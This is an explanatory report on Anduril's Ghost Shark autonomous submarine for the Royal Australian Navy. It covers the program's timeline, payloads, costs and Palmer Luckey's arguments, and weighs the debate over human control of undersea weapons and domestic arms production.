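# Palmer Luckey on autonomous submarines, Ghost Shark and AUKUS

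## What are Dive-LD and Ghost Shark, and what has Australia received?

Ghost Shark is an uncrewed submarine that the American weapons company Anduril builds in Sydney with the Royal Australian Navy and Australian defence scientists. Navies call it an extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle, or XL-AUV, which means an uncrewed submarine big enough to carry sizeable cargo or weapons over long distances. Dive-LD is a smaller uncrewed submarine that Anduril used as the testbed for Ghost Shark. Australia has ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks for A$1.7 billion.

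Palmer Luckey first became known for virtual reality. He started the headset company Oculus, sold it to Facebook in 2014 for about US$2 billion, and left Facebook in 2017, the same year he co-founded Anduril. He is Anduril's public face but not its chief executive. In Australia, most of the talking about Ghost Shark is done by David Goodrich, who runs Anduril Australia; Shane Arnott, the engineer who led the company's maritime work; and Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry.

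Anduril makes drones, missiles, sensors and the software that connects them, and it tends to develop products with its own money before a government orders them. It entered the undersea business that way in early 2022, when it bought Dive Technologies, the startup that designed Dive-LD. Defence Blog's *Australian Navy buys Ghost Shark autonomous submarines* quotes Anduril as saying the purchase came months before any formal deal with a government.

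AUKUS is the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia gets nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other advanced military technology, including undersea drones. Ghost Shark began outside both pillars, and in April 2024 the government promised only that the navy would explore possible links with AUKUS (Defence Ministers, *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready*, 2024).

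### How the vehicles work

Anduril sells Dive-LD openly and says it can dive to 6,000 metres and operate for about ten days.

Seawater fills most of Ghost Shark's hull, which is possible because nobody is aboard. A crewed submarine has to keep a large volume of air at surface pressure for the people inside, while the water pressure outside rises by roughly one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. The submarine's main hull must withstand the difference, which takes thick steel and a lot of skilled welding. In the flooded part of Ghost Shark, the pressure is the same on both sides of the shell, so the shell mainly has to give the vehicle its shape. Electronics and other parts that must stay dry sit in sealed compartments, which are much easier to make strong because they are small. Anything in the flooded part must either tolerate seawater or have its own watertight case.

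The vehicle is built in sections. Arnott told TWZ in *Everything We Just Learned About The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine* that the nose and tail are separate pieces and the payload part between them can be extended. The payload is whatever the vehicle carries for a mission, such as sensors, mines, drones or supplies. Each middle section has its own power and data connections, and the navy can fill it with whatever fits. Arnott also said that, unlike many rival designs, the vehicle has no large masts along its back, so a payload can leave in almost any direction.

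Ghost Shark has an electric motor, and according to Anduril's announcement on PRWire, *Anduril awarded $1.7bn Ghost Shark Program of Record*, it can run long missions without surfacing. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle is out of contact with its operators much of the time. Ghost Shark therefore carries Lattice, Anduril's software for linking sensors and vehicles so that one person can direct several of them. Lattice also has to run Ghost Shark itself when nobody can reach it. Arnott has described the vehicle as a "mothership" whose software would direct smaller drones. The next section covers how much a person would still decide.

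Crews can launch Ghost Shark without a submarine base. At a press conference in October 2025, Conroy explained that it fits in a standard shipping container and that crews can launch it from wharves and ships (Defence Ministers, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025). Officials have told the public much less about how they recover it.

Most of Ghost Shark's technical details are secret, including its length, speed, range and diving depth, as is the size of the fleet. Public information consists of hints and estimates. Defense Daily's *Anduril Wins $1.12 Billion Australia Contract For Ghost Shark USV* reports that it can operate for months at a time, and Goodrich says only that it can travel "a very, very long way". The Nightly's *Australian navy to soon operate ‘ghost shark’ submarine drones* puts its height at roughly two metres. The figure of 10 to 30 metres often quoted alongside its name is the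 Department of Defence's description of XL-AUVs in general.

The container is a better guide to Ghost Shark's length. Conroy called it a "14-foot" container, but that is not a standard size and he probably meant 40. A 40-foot container is about 12 metres long inside. If a complete Ghost Shark fits in one, the basic version cannot be longer than that, though extra payload sections could make it longer.

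### From agreement to factory

The program began with an agreement in May 2022. Under the terms the Australian Department of Defence (2022) announced on 1 June, the company and the government would share the cost of three prototypes over three years and have a vehicle ready for manufacture at the end of 2025. A smaller vehicle would come to Australia first so that testing could start in early 2023. This vehicle, a Dive-LD built in the United States, was on display in Sydney on 12 December 2022 when the department revealed the name Ghost Shark.

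The first Ghost Shark prototype appeared in April 2024, a year early according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). A few months later, an Australian air force C-17 transport flew another Ghost Shark to Hawaii in a shipping container, around the time of RIMPAC, the large naval exercise that the US Navy leads there. Anduril had built this vehicle with its own money, in addition to Australia's three, and wanted it in the United States for tests with American payloads. The extra vehicle probably explains why Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* counts four prototypes while ministers count three. Australia's second and third prototypes arrived before June 2025, according to *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (Willett, 2026).

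On 10 September 2025 the government announced the A$1.7 billion contract. It runs for five years and, according to *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025), pays for delivery, maintenance and further development. The contract moved Ghost Shark from an experiment to a program of record, with its own continuing place in the defence budget. The government won't say how many vehicles it ordered, but Conroy has put the initial order "in the dozens". If that means at least 24, the contract comes to at most A$71 million per vehicle, and each vehicle must cost less than that because the total also covers maintenance and development.

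The factory opened in Sydney on 31 October 2025. It covers 7,400 square metres and has a tank where workers check each vehicle's buoyancy and electrical systems before it goes to sea, according to Anduril's announcement in Seapower's *Ghost Shark factory opens in Sydney*. A finished vehicle stood on the stage, and Goodrich told reporters it was the navy's first and would be delivered in January.

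### Did the navy get it in January 2026?

Possibly, but nobody has shown it in public.

Some of the coverage is misleading about delivery. In November 2025, Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark extra large AUV delivered to Australian Navy* (2025) described a vehicle that, despite the headline, was only ready for sea acceptance testing, the trials in which a buyer checks a product before taking it over. Delivery was still to come in January. Willett writes that the first production vehicle was "completed" in January 2026, which isn't the same as a handover. That date is also hard to reconcile with Conroy's presentation of the vehicle in October as already off the assembly line and in testing. Willett's article also dates the September contract to August, so its chronology may be unreliable.

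In a speech to the defence industry on 18 February 2026, which his office published as *Australian Defence Magazine Congress 2026*, Conroy praised Ghost Shark at some length and boasted of the speed of the order, but did not say that the navy had received one. This is weak evidence that no handover had taken place, particularly because the program is secretive. Still, Conroy had publicly given the January date himself, and ministers usually announce when they have met a deadline.

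The navy had production vehicles by October 2026, according to the minister, Conroy. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026) reprints a government release in which he says Ghost Sharks are coming off the production line "at an increasing rate" and being delivered to the navy. He did not say how many had been delivered or when the first arrived. Australia has therefore received three prototypes and an undisclosed number of production vehicles, the first of which was delivered between January and October 2026.

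Neither the navy nor Anduril has released any results from acceptance testing. The closest thing to independent evidence concerns earlier sea trials. Around the time of the 2025 contract, defence industry figures told The Nightly about numerous teething problems with the technology, and the government insisted that it had dealt with the concerns from those trials. The critics were anonymous and the government gave no details, so outsiders can conclude only that the trials did not go entirely smoothly.

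### The payloads of October 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the public knew only that Ghost Shark was meant for surveillance, reconnaissance and "strike". On 19 October, Conroy presented three payloads at the Sydney factory and said the government had approved them after secret trials. *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026), an AFP report from the event published by eNCA, lists up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and ALTIUS aerial drones for reconnaissance and attack.

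Linnemann (2026), in *„Der Ghost Shark hat jetzt Zähne“*, reports that the special-forces equipment travels in containers that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group developed. Ghost Shark would leave them unseen on the seabed for troops to collect later. Linnemann also says the drones come out of a launcher with 12 tubes. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, says they are ALTIUS-600s and describes them as loitering munitions, drones that can circle before they attack.

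Of the three, only the drones have been demonstrated publicly. Two days after the announcement, Anduril released a video of a test at sea in which a Ghost Shark extends the launcher and fires drones into the air. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, also spotted two masts that the vehicle can raise, which were not visible on the 2024 prototype. The video is good evidence that the launcher works, but Anduril chose the footage, and a successful launch doesn't show that a drone can find and hit a target.

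The evidence for the mines and the seabed caches is the hardware displayed in the factory and Conroy's statement about secret trials. Conroy said Ghost Shark had proved that day that it was ready for operations, but an outsider could not verify this from a factory display and one video. The anonymous newsletter Ghost Fleet Journal (2026) also objects, in *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, that disclosing a payload does not show that it performs repeatedly in operation.

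The payloads may not have been new either. Anduril said in its September 2025 announcement that it had designed and delivered several payloads during the development program. If these three were among them, October 2026 is when the public heard about them, and the date can't be used to judge whether progress was fast or slow.

### How fast was it?

Everyone involved in Ghost Shark advertises its speed, so it is worth asking what it was fast compared with.

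Luckey made the most demanding promise in August 2022, when he said a 30-metre vehicle would be ready within a year. The first prototype appeared in public in April 2024, eight months late. It was also much smaller than he had described. If the argument from the shipping container holds, it is at most 12 metres long. Thirty metres is the top of the range that the Department of Defence had published for such vehicles in June 2022, so Luckey may have been quoting the upper limit of the class rather than the length of a specific design.

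Arnott told reporters in April 2024 that the prototype had been at sea "for some time" and pointed to its dents, but would not say for how long. Its first swim may therefore have been much closer to Luckey's date than its unveiling was, though the length he gave is still wrong.

The program did well against its contract. Australia got three prototypes in about three years, as planned. The claim that the first came a year early is hard to check, since the 2022 announcement gave no separate date for it. The program only had to have a design ready to manufacture by the end of 2025, but a production vehicle already existed by the end of October. Delivery slipped slightly. In April 2024 the department expected the navy to have its first production vehicle by the end of 2025. The date later moved to January 2026, so even if Anduril met it, the vehicle arrived a few weeks later than the department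 had expected.

Conroy's remark at the factory that only three months would separate the contract from the first delivery also overstates the speed. The gap from 10 September to January is closer to four months. More importantly, the vehicle was already at the factory seven weeks after the announcement, which suggests that much of the work was done before the announcement. The two sides had been paying to prepare for production since August 2024.

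Anduril likes to compare Ghost Shark with Orca, the XL-AUV that Boeing builds for the US Navy. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, argued in Defense One's *Australia got a new sub drone far faster than the US Navy* that the company could not have done the same in the United States, because the navy there had already committed to its own program. Boeing delivered the first of five Orca prototypes in December 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, had found that the program was three years late and 64 percent over budget by 2022. Forecast International puts the overrun at US$242 million. Ghost Shark's whole development contract was worth A$140 million, about US$90 million at the time, which is less than half of Orca's overrun.

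That difference is still large after allowing for the obvious objections. Orca is a much bigger vehicle, about 26 metres long with its payload section, so the two navies were buying different things. A public auditor reported Orca's problems, while the claim that Ghost Shark is "on budget and ahead of schedule" comes from the minister who bought it and the company that sold it. Boeing also handed over its first Orca four months before Ghost Shark's unveiling, so Anduril wasn't first, but it started years later and nearly caught up, which is impressive.

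### Who paid the first A$140 million?

*Anduril's Ghost Shark Enters Program of Record*, a page by the investor DFJ Growth, quotes Luckey as saying of the program, "We bet on ourselves." How far that is true depends on a sum, and there are two accounts of it.

In the first, the company and the government each contributed A$70 million of the A$140 million, Goodrich told Janes. Naval News' *Australia and Anduril jointly invest to promote Ghost Shark production* reports the same split. *Ghost Shark Mission Zero*, from the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), the defence department's office for speeding up new technology, describes the A$140 million as "jointly contributed" and lists the additional A$20.1 million of August 2024 separately.

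The second account comes from the September 2025 contract announcement, in which ministers wrote that the Australian government had itself invested about A$140 million since 2022. Janes and The Nightly repeated this account.

Buyer and seller both described an equal split while the work was under way, so that account is the more reliable one for the original three-prototype contract. The 2025 sentence covers "payloads and production facilities" as well as the vehicle. Half of the first contract plus the later A$20.1 million comes to about A$90 million of public money. Either the government spent roughly another A$50 million on payloads, facilities and related work, which is plausible, or whoever drafted the announcement mistook the old joint total for the government's share. There is no way to tell which without a breakdown of the spending.

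Luckey's remark is partly right in both cases. Anduril bought Dive Technologies and built the Hawaii vehicle at its own risk, but Australian taxpayers provided at least half the money for the three prototypes that led to the order.

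## Why does Luckey want uncrewed submarines in the Pacific, and who would control them?

Luckey made the case for Ghost Shark on a visit to Australia in April 2023, in an opinion piece and a Guardian interview. In the opinion piece, *Anduril Founder* (2023), he argues that Australia has a small population and a vast coastline, so its forces need machines that let a few people cover a lot of sea. Ghost Sharks would patrol the maritime border, find out what is moving underwater and make it harder for foreign submarines to operate there.

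In the interview Hurst (2023) published as *Future undersea warfare will rely on uncrewed submarines as ocean becomes 'transparent'*, Luckey said that a smaller vehicle using less power is harder to detect, can dive much deeper than most crewed submarines, and can do many missions more cheaply while its operators stay out of harm's way. He therefore expects undersea warfare to depend on large numbers of autonomous vehicles "managed by relatively small numbers of people". He also argued that an opponent is less likely to attack a country it knows has such weapons. He thinks Russia, for example, would probably have left Ukraine alone if Ukraine had been a well-armed "prickly porcupine" from the start.

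### The limits Luckey sets

Luckey does not want to replace crewed submarines. A gap may open between the retirement of Australia's ageing Collins-class submarines and the arrival of nuclear-powered ones. In August 2022 Luckey said Ghost Shark could help "mitigate" the problem, but "we're not going to fix the problem", according to ANZDD's *Robotic submarines fast-tracked for local build to plug capability gap* (2022), a reprint of a Guardian report. He said navies would always need crewed submarines to move special forces, carry loads over a certain size and make military decisions. With the seabed caches that Conroy unveiled in October 2026, Ghost Shark can now deliver equipment for special forces, but the troops still need another way to get there.

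By 2023 Luckey was saying that large submarines, which are easier to detect, would stay out of closely watched waters and Ghost Sharks would go in. Goodrich agrees that the force will be "always a hybrid", in his words from SLDinfo's *Ghost Shark and the Strategic Opportunity*. The navy's chief, Mark Hammond, went further. When a reporter asked in October 2025 whether the fleet would become predominantly uncrewed, he said the advantages of scale would push it in that direction, according to the transcript from Defence Ministers.

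### Does it save people, and does the coast need it?

A Virginia-class submarine, the American type that Australia plans to buy, has a crew of about 130. Ghost Shark has no crew, but people still have to plan its missions, load it, repair it, recover it and study what it brings back. The United States Studies Centre's *US and Australian progress in autonomous warfare at sea* notes that the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, has become a standard example of an uncrewed system that needs more people overall. Ghost Fleet Journal adds that a navy could own many vehicles and still have too few qualified payload teams to use them. Luckey's argument depends on how many people it takes to keep one Ghost Shark at sea, which neither Anduril nor the navy has published.

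The coastline is a weaker reason for buying Ghost Shark than the opinion piece suggests, because Australia already has Bluebottle, a small solar-powered boat with radar and a towed sonar, to watch the coast. Conroy said in Defence Ministers' *Television Interview, ABC Newcastle* (2024) that a string of these boats around the country could monitor for submarines and illegal fishing.

Ministers describe Ghost Shark differently. Conroy has stressed that it can strike "a very long way from Australia", and the defence minister, Richard Marles, called it a "lethal capability" in Defence Ministers' *Television Interview, Nine* (2025). Luckey's piece describes a border patrol, but the government bought a submarine that can also attack far from home. The better argument for buying it is the one in the interview, that it can enter waters too dangerous for a crewed submarine.

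### Are small submarines harder to find?

"It stands to reason," Luckey told Hurst, and he is partly right. Navies find submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery, propellers and water rushing past the hull, and a vehicle that uses less power usually makes less of it. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which is usually weaker from a smaller hull. But navies have spent decades making crewed submarines quiet, and size alone does not show how well Anduril has done the same work. Ghost Shark's acoustic signature, the sound by which it could be detected, is secret.

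Luckey's claim about depth is plausible because Ghost Shark has a flooded hull and Dive-LD can reach 6,000 metres, but Ghost Shark's own depth limit is secret. The US Navy says only that its attack submarines can go below about 240 metres.

Luckey also said that the oceans were "becoming more transparent", meaning that submarines will be harder to hide. Researchers disagree about whether this is happening, and a great deal of Australian money depends on the answer.

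The best-known pessimistic study is *Transparent Oceans?*, published by the Australian National University in 2020. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether science would make it possible to find nuclear-armed submarines by the 2050s. They assessed broad fields of research that could help either to detect submarines or to hide them, using Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. They concluded that the oceans were "likely", and from some perspectives "very likely", to become transparent. Accounting for better hiding techniques only lowered the estimate from very likely to likely. These estimates depend on structured judgements about science three decades ahead, and are only as reliable as those judgements.

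The study is based on the idea that a submarine leaves many traces besides sound. In ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, some of the same researchers explain that a submarine stirs up the water, changes the water's chemistry and biology, and disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) describes newer Chinese work on detecting such traces. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported a seabed sensor that picks up the electromagnetic waves from a turning propeller nearly 20 kilometres away, about ten times the previous range. Another group described a quantum magnetometer, an extremely sensitive detector of magnetic fields, that a drone can carry. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan to link sensors from the seabed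 to space across the western Pacific.

Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* and came to the opposite conclusion. Sanchez found that only AI that helps analysts pick submarines out of passive sonar recordings offers a real improvement, and that the improvement is gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to ballistic-missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

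Marles told the Guardian's politics podcast that it would be "negligently risky" to do without submarines on a bet that the sea will become transparent by 2050. In September 2025, when the Guardian asked whether Ghost Shark was a hedge against that future, he said it would "complement" crewed submarines and that the technology for hiding them was improving too. Hammond, standing beside him, said he had been hearing about transparent oceans for 31 years. His point about failed predictions is fair, but both men were defending a purchase they were responsible for.

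Sanchez makes the stronger case about the technologies because he tests specific claims about detection. But both studies are about submarines that carry nuclear missiles and can hide in remote ocean. Australia's submarines will not carry nuclear weapons, and they would do some of their work in straits and coastal waters, where an opponent can place sensors close together. Those waters could become dangerous for them even if submarines generally remain hard to detect at sea.

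Luckey's argument only requires that submarines become somewhat easier to detect. Uncrewed submarines are most useful when the risk of detection is too high to send a crew but the navy can accept losing a machine. If the whole ocean became transparent, an opponent would find Ghost Sharks too, and if nothing changed, crewed submarines could keep doing the job.

### What can be said about the cost?

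The number of vehicles the navy can afford to lose depends on their price. Each would cost at most about A$71 million, including maintenance and development, in an order of 24, or A$47 million in an order of 36.

Comparing the Ghost Shark's price with that of the nuclear submarines is close to meaningless. The highest official estimate for the nuclear submarines is A$368 billion by the mid-2050s. Spread over three American submarines and eight built in Australia, that is about A$33 billion each, or the price of more than 450 Ghost Sharks. But the A$368 billion also pays for shipyards, bases, training and decades of operation, while the Ghost Shark contract lasts five years. Hammond expects crewed submarines to serve for 30 years and does not expect that of the first Ghost Shark. A crewed submarine can also carry far more, sustain high speed and respond to unplanned situations.

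Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would add up the cost of doing one job, such as watching a strait for a year, with crewed and with uncrewed submarines, including lost vehicles. Still, Luckey is very probably right that uncrewed submarines are cheaper for the jobs that both can do. Even replacing a A$71 million vehicle every five years would cost the navy about A$425 million over 30 years. A single new Virginia-class submarine costs the US Navy more than US$4 billion before operating costs.

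### Would it deter anyone?

In an Axios interview recorded in March 2026 and published in July, Luckey said Anduril had proved itself in Ukraine and the Middle East but was "really just beginning to deliver" in Australia. According to Defence Connect's *Tech talk*, he would not yet call the work there effective, because Australia is not at war.

This is candid, but it makes combat the test, and a deterrent that works prevents combat. The Ukrainian example can't be tested either, since nobody can rerun 2022 with a better-armed Ukraine. Short of a war, the most useful evidence would come from repeated exercises in which the navy's own submarine hunters try to find Ghost Sharks, but the navy would be unlikely to publish the results.

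Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the weapon. Speaking about cruise missiles for Taiwan in *Hawaiian shirts, shorts and cutting-edge weapons* (2026), Luckey says, "You want China to know that these types of things exist." Australia keeps Ghost Shark's numbers and range secret and relies on uncertainty instead. Conroy has pointed out that any shipping container near the water could hold a Ghost Shark. That would complicate an attacker's planning, but also give the attacker a reason to treat civilian wharves as military targets.

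### Why nobody can watch over it all the time

Luckey envisions a few people managing many vehicles. This is easy to imagine with aerial drones, which can stay in radio contact, but harder with submarines because seawater blocks most radio signals.

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity, so a radio wave that enters the water drives small electric currents that turn its energy into heat. In typical seawater, the distance in metres over which a signal drops to about 37 percent of its strength is roughly 250 divided by the square root of its frequency in hertz. For a signal at one million hertz, in the range of AM radio, that distance is 25 centimetres, and after two and a half metres less than a twenty-thousandth of the strength is left. Satellite links use much higher frequencies, so their signals fade over even shorter distances.

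Very low frequency radio waves travel further through seawater. At 20,000 hertz the same distance is about 1.8 metres, so a powerful transmitter on land can reach a submarine some way below the surface. Navies have used such stations for decades, but the stations need enormous antennas and send data about as fast as an old teleprinter. The submarine cannot reply the same way because it has no room for an antenna that large.

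Sound travels much better in water, but at only about 1.5 kilometres per second, so a question and its answer take more than two minutes over 100 kilometres. Water also absorbs high-pitched sound quickly, so long-range links must use low frequencies, which carry little data. Echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal further. Such a link may carry a short text message but not live video.

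Sending a signal by sound also reveals the sender. A Ghost Shark can listen for orders without revealing itself, so a commander could in principle send a short instruction to abort. Approving an attack is harder because the commander would need to know what the vehicle has found. The vehicle would have to transmit that information, and an enemy might hear it. It could instead rise and put an antenna above the water. The two masts that Newdick and Rogoway spotted in the October 2026 video may be partly for this, but radar can detect a mast.

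In practice, then, a small team would plan the missions, set the limits and wait for the vehicles to report. Conroy described autonomous vehicles in much the same way in 2024, saying "you can set a mission parameter, and they go away and do that".

### Who would decide to use force?

Luckey said in August 2022 that "having a human in the loop is critical". The phrase usually means that a person must approve the use of force before a machine carries it out. In a talk in Sydney that month, he promised that Anduril's software would make no life-or-death decision without a person "directly responsible" for it. The same evening, he said that people could not individually pilot "billions of robots". Scott-Stevenson, in *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, thought the two statements conflicted. They are compatible if a person approves each attack without steering each robot,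 but approval still requires a working communications link, which a submerged vehicle often lacks.

Luckey has since put less weight on the promise. In an April 2025 TED talk, reported in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, he rejected the rule that a robot should never pull the trigger. He wants people to judge each use separately and ask whether somebody is taking responsibility for it. Later that year he told Fox News that there was "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", which Thubron quotes in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. He does set some limits. In the Axios interview he said Anduril had never built facial recognition into its systems, because it is too easy to fool to be used for choosing whom to kill.

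He also thinks such decisions belong to elected governments. In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, he told Fortune (2026) that it would be "really, really dangerous" for technology executives to have more power over foreign policy than the president. If the same principle applies in Australia, the rules for Ghost Shark are up to the government, and Anduril's 2022 promise does little to determine them.

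Conroy and Hammond have both been asked about Ghost Shark's risks, but neither said who would authorise an attack, and Anduril does not appear to have said so either. In 2024, Conroy said that Australia always follows international law and that engineers were working on safety in busy sea lanes. A reporter questioned Hammond, by then chief of the whole defence force, in August 2026. He left a ban on fully autonomous weapons to the government and said that AI lets Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine" (Department of Defence, 2026). When the reporter asked whether Australia would follow enemies who took humans out of the loop, he talked about the value of allies.

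How much control a person has may depend on the payload. An aerial drone is back in radio range once it leaves the water, so a person could approve its target unless the link is jammed. With a sea mine, the last human decision is where to lay it and how to set it. After that, the mine responds to whatever its sensors pick up.

Australia has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the protocol requires it to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon's users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The article does not require a person to approve each attack.

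Software updates make the review harder because they can change how a weapon behaves after the lawyers have finished, and Anduril intends to keep updating Ghost Shark. Australia has not published a review of the vehicle or its payloads. RMIT University's *Australia’s Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles*, which the defence department funded, warns that civilians who operate such vehicles remotely may become targets. That could include Anduril's staff if the navy relies on them to run the vehicles.

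### The case against, and Luckey's answer

CBS asked Luckey about the UN Secretary-General's view that autonomous weapons are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", according to *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile opinion piece in Current Affairs. Critics have an especially good practical argument against using such weapons underwater. A commander who releases an armed vehicle for weeks cannot foresee every ship it will meet. If it mistakes a neutral submarine for an enemy one, nobody may know in time to stop it, and the commander is formally responsible for a decision he or she had no chance to make.

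Luckey replies in his TED talk that autonomous weapons are not new. Anti-ship mines act without a human decision, and warships have long had defences that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves. He argues that refusing to use AI means keeping mines that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. He also argues that remote control would not solve the problem, because an enemy could win by jamming the link.

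Luckey's point about remote control is his best, and it is stronger for Ghost Shark than for almost any other weapon because the sea cuts the link even without enemy interference. In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Powell quotes the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker making the related argument that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable link, and anyone with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. According to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*, Sam Tangredi of the US Naval War College also expects uncrewed systems to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime.

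The precedents help Luckey less. A warship's automatic guns protect a crew who are aboard and can switch them off. Sea mines did so much damage to neutral shipping that governments agreed on rules for them in 1907, so they support the case for regulation as much as the case for autonomy. A smarter mine is better only if it can tell targets apart, and Anduril has shown no public evidence that Ghost Shark can.

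Governments have so far settled on a looser standard. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on these weapons agreed that "human responsibility" for the use of force must be retained, according to Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). That wording fits well with Luckey's test, which is whether people are taking responsibility. Powell reports that Australia opposes a new binding treaty because it considers existing law sufficient.

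Holding someone responsible afterwards depends on finding out what happened. Glen Schafer, who used to run an Australian research centre on autonomous systems, told Powell that a machine can record every data point and decision, so investigators can check whether its actions were lawful. For a Ghost Shark, investigators would have those records only if the vehicle returned or sent them back before an enemy sank or captured it.

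## Why does Luckey want allies to build weapons at home?

Luckey gives three reasons: American export approval is slow, a country cut off by war has to make its own weapons, and the United States should arm its allies instead of fighting for them. All three are also reasons to buy from Anduril. Only the second requires a factory in the country that will use the weapons.

### Getting around American export approval

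In a 2022 interview that Garman published in *From Facebook to defence industry*, Luckey explained why Anduril had come to Australia. He praised the country's engineers and complained about US export controls. He said the United States has good reasons to control arms exports, but designed its system for companies that might release new hardware every ten years. Anduril's Ghost, a small surveillance drone, was on its fourth major version in five years. Luckey expected to manufacture in Australia and sell from there to Taiwan, Korea and European allies "much more quickly" than he could from the United States.

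However, the American rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), still apply to American weapons technology abroad. If a factory in Sydney builds a weapon from controlled American drawings, or puts a controlled American part in it, the seller generally still needs the US government's permission to send it to Taiwan. Moving the assembly line to Australia helps only if the design and the sensitive parts are Australian too. Goodrich acknowledged in the same interview that American restrictions would affect some of Anduril's products.

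### Making weapons after the imports stop

Luckey argues for domestic weapons production mainly in the case of Taiwan, which could not count on importing weapons during a war with China. In Forbes Australia's *Submarines and Silicon Valley* (2025), he said the island must be able to produce them on "day 10, day 100, day 1000", in small workshops around the countryside. An occupying army would then face people who could keep making cruise missiles. His example is Anduril's Barracuda, a cruise missile that he says workers can build with ten simple hand tools. In *I Saw the Future of War* (2025), a speech to students in Taipei, Luckey said success in war now depends on using new technology "in the largest numbers".

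Luckey thinks a country can mass-produce only the weapons its existing industry knows how to make. He says American planners in the Second World War designed weapons around what car plants could build. Nobody could make an F-35 fighter in a pickup-truck factory today, so Anduril is "trying to build submarines that can be built in car factories".

Luckey applies this to Australia too. He told Forbes Australia that the Sydney factory could not make ten times as many Ghost Sharks in an emergency, but that other plants could switch to making them. Ghost Shark is a good candidate because its flooded hull avoids much of the difficult welding that a crewed submarine needs. Australia's last car factory closed in 2017, so firms that make trucks, boats and mining equipment would have to do the work. ASCA lists ten companies that have partnered with Anduril to manufacture the vehicle "if required",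 which may be the start of such a reserve.

Goodrich argued for making weapons in Australia before a parliamentary committee on 25 November 2025. Defence Connect's *Production capacity is the new military deterrence, says Anduril Australia* quotes him as saying that "Production capacity is deterrence" and that a global conflict would make the pandemic's shortages "look like a picnic". He also conceded that Australia cannot make everything. That is a problem for Ghost Shark, because an assembly line stops when it runs out of one imported part, and Anduril has not published where the batteries, chips and motors come from.

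A single factory in a suburb is also an easy target. Anduril executive Gregory Kausner proposed to American lawmakers that allies reduce this risk by sharing one basic hull, making their own payloads for it and using interchangeable parts (*Opening Remarks of Gregory M. Kausner*, 2024). An attack on one country's plant would then do less damage to the others' production.

### The world gun store

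In an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded on 7 May, Luckey defended his line that the United States should go "from being the world police to being the world gun store". He does not want Americans to die for countries that will not fight for themselves, and he thinks Afghanistan was one. He believes countries that will fight should be able to buy what they need. Like a good store, he argues, the United States should deliver on time, keep weapons in stock and remember that its customers can go to China or Russia instead.

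Luckey himself raised the objection that perhaps the United States should tightly control its weapons and not let Japan and Germany "do their own thing", given what happened in the Second World War. He called this "a reasonable critique" but replied that Americans would not support another large ground war, even for a good cause. He may be right about the voters, but arming other countries is still risky. For example, the Taliban captured a great deal of American-supplied equipment when the Afghan government fell in 2021.

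The gun store comparison does not explain why allies need factories, since a store can also sell from its own warehouse. Anduril's other founders have given reasons. Matt Grimm told Defence Connect that the company wants to support "sovereign industrial capabilities" in partner countries. Anduril paid for the Defence Connect reporter's visit to its headquarters. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, said he would like those countries to treat this kind of production as "an extension of statecraft".

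### Who takes the risk?

Many large weapons programs run on cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Luckey objects that a contractor can then earn more by taking longer and spending more. He calls Anduril a "defense product company", meaning that it chooses what to develop, pays for the work and sells the result. Anduril therefore gains from making the product more cheaply, but it loses its money if nobody buys.

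Anduril keeps the intellectual property from its research because it pays for the work itself. Luckey told Garman that if the US government had paid, it would own "huge chunks" of the results, and the company could never have expanded abroad so quickly.

The model also needs patient investors. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that Anduril earns a margin of about 40 percent on its most mature products and puts "100% of our revenue" back into research and development, compared with 1 to 3 percent at many rivals. He presumably means profit, since Anduril also has to pay for materials and factory workers. He expects the company to be able to keep doing this for at least another four or five years. He accepts that the model does not suit some products, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, which no company could build in the hope that the navy would buy one.

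Ghost Shark only partly followed the model Luckey described in 2022, when he said, "If we fail, we lose the money and not the taxpayers." The Australian government was paying half the cost of the three prototypes, so taxpayers would have lost that money if the prototypes had failed.

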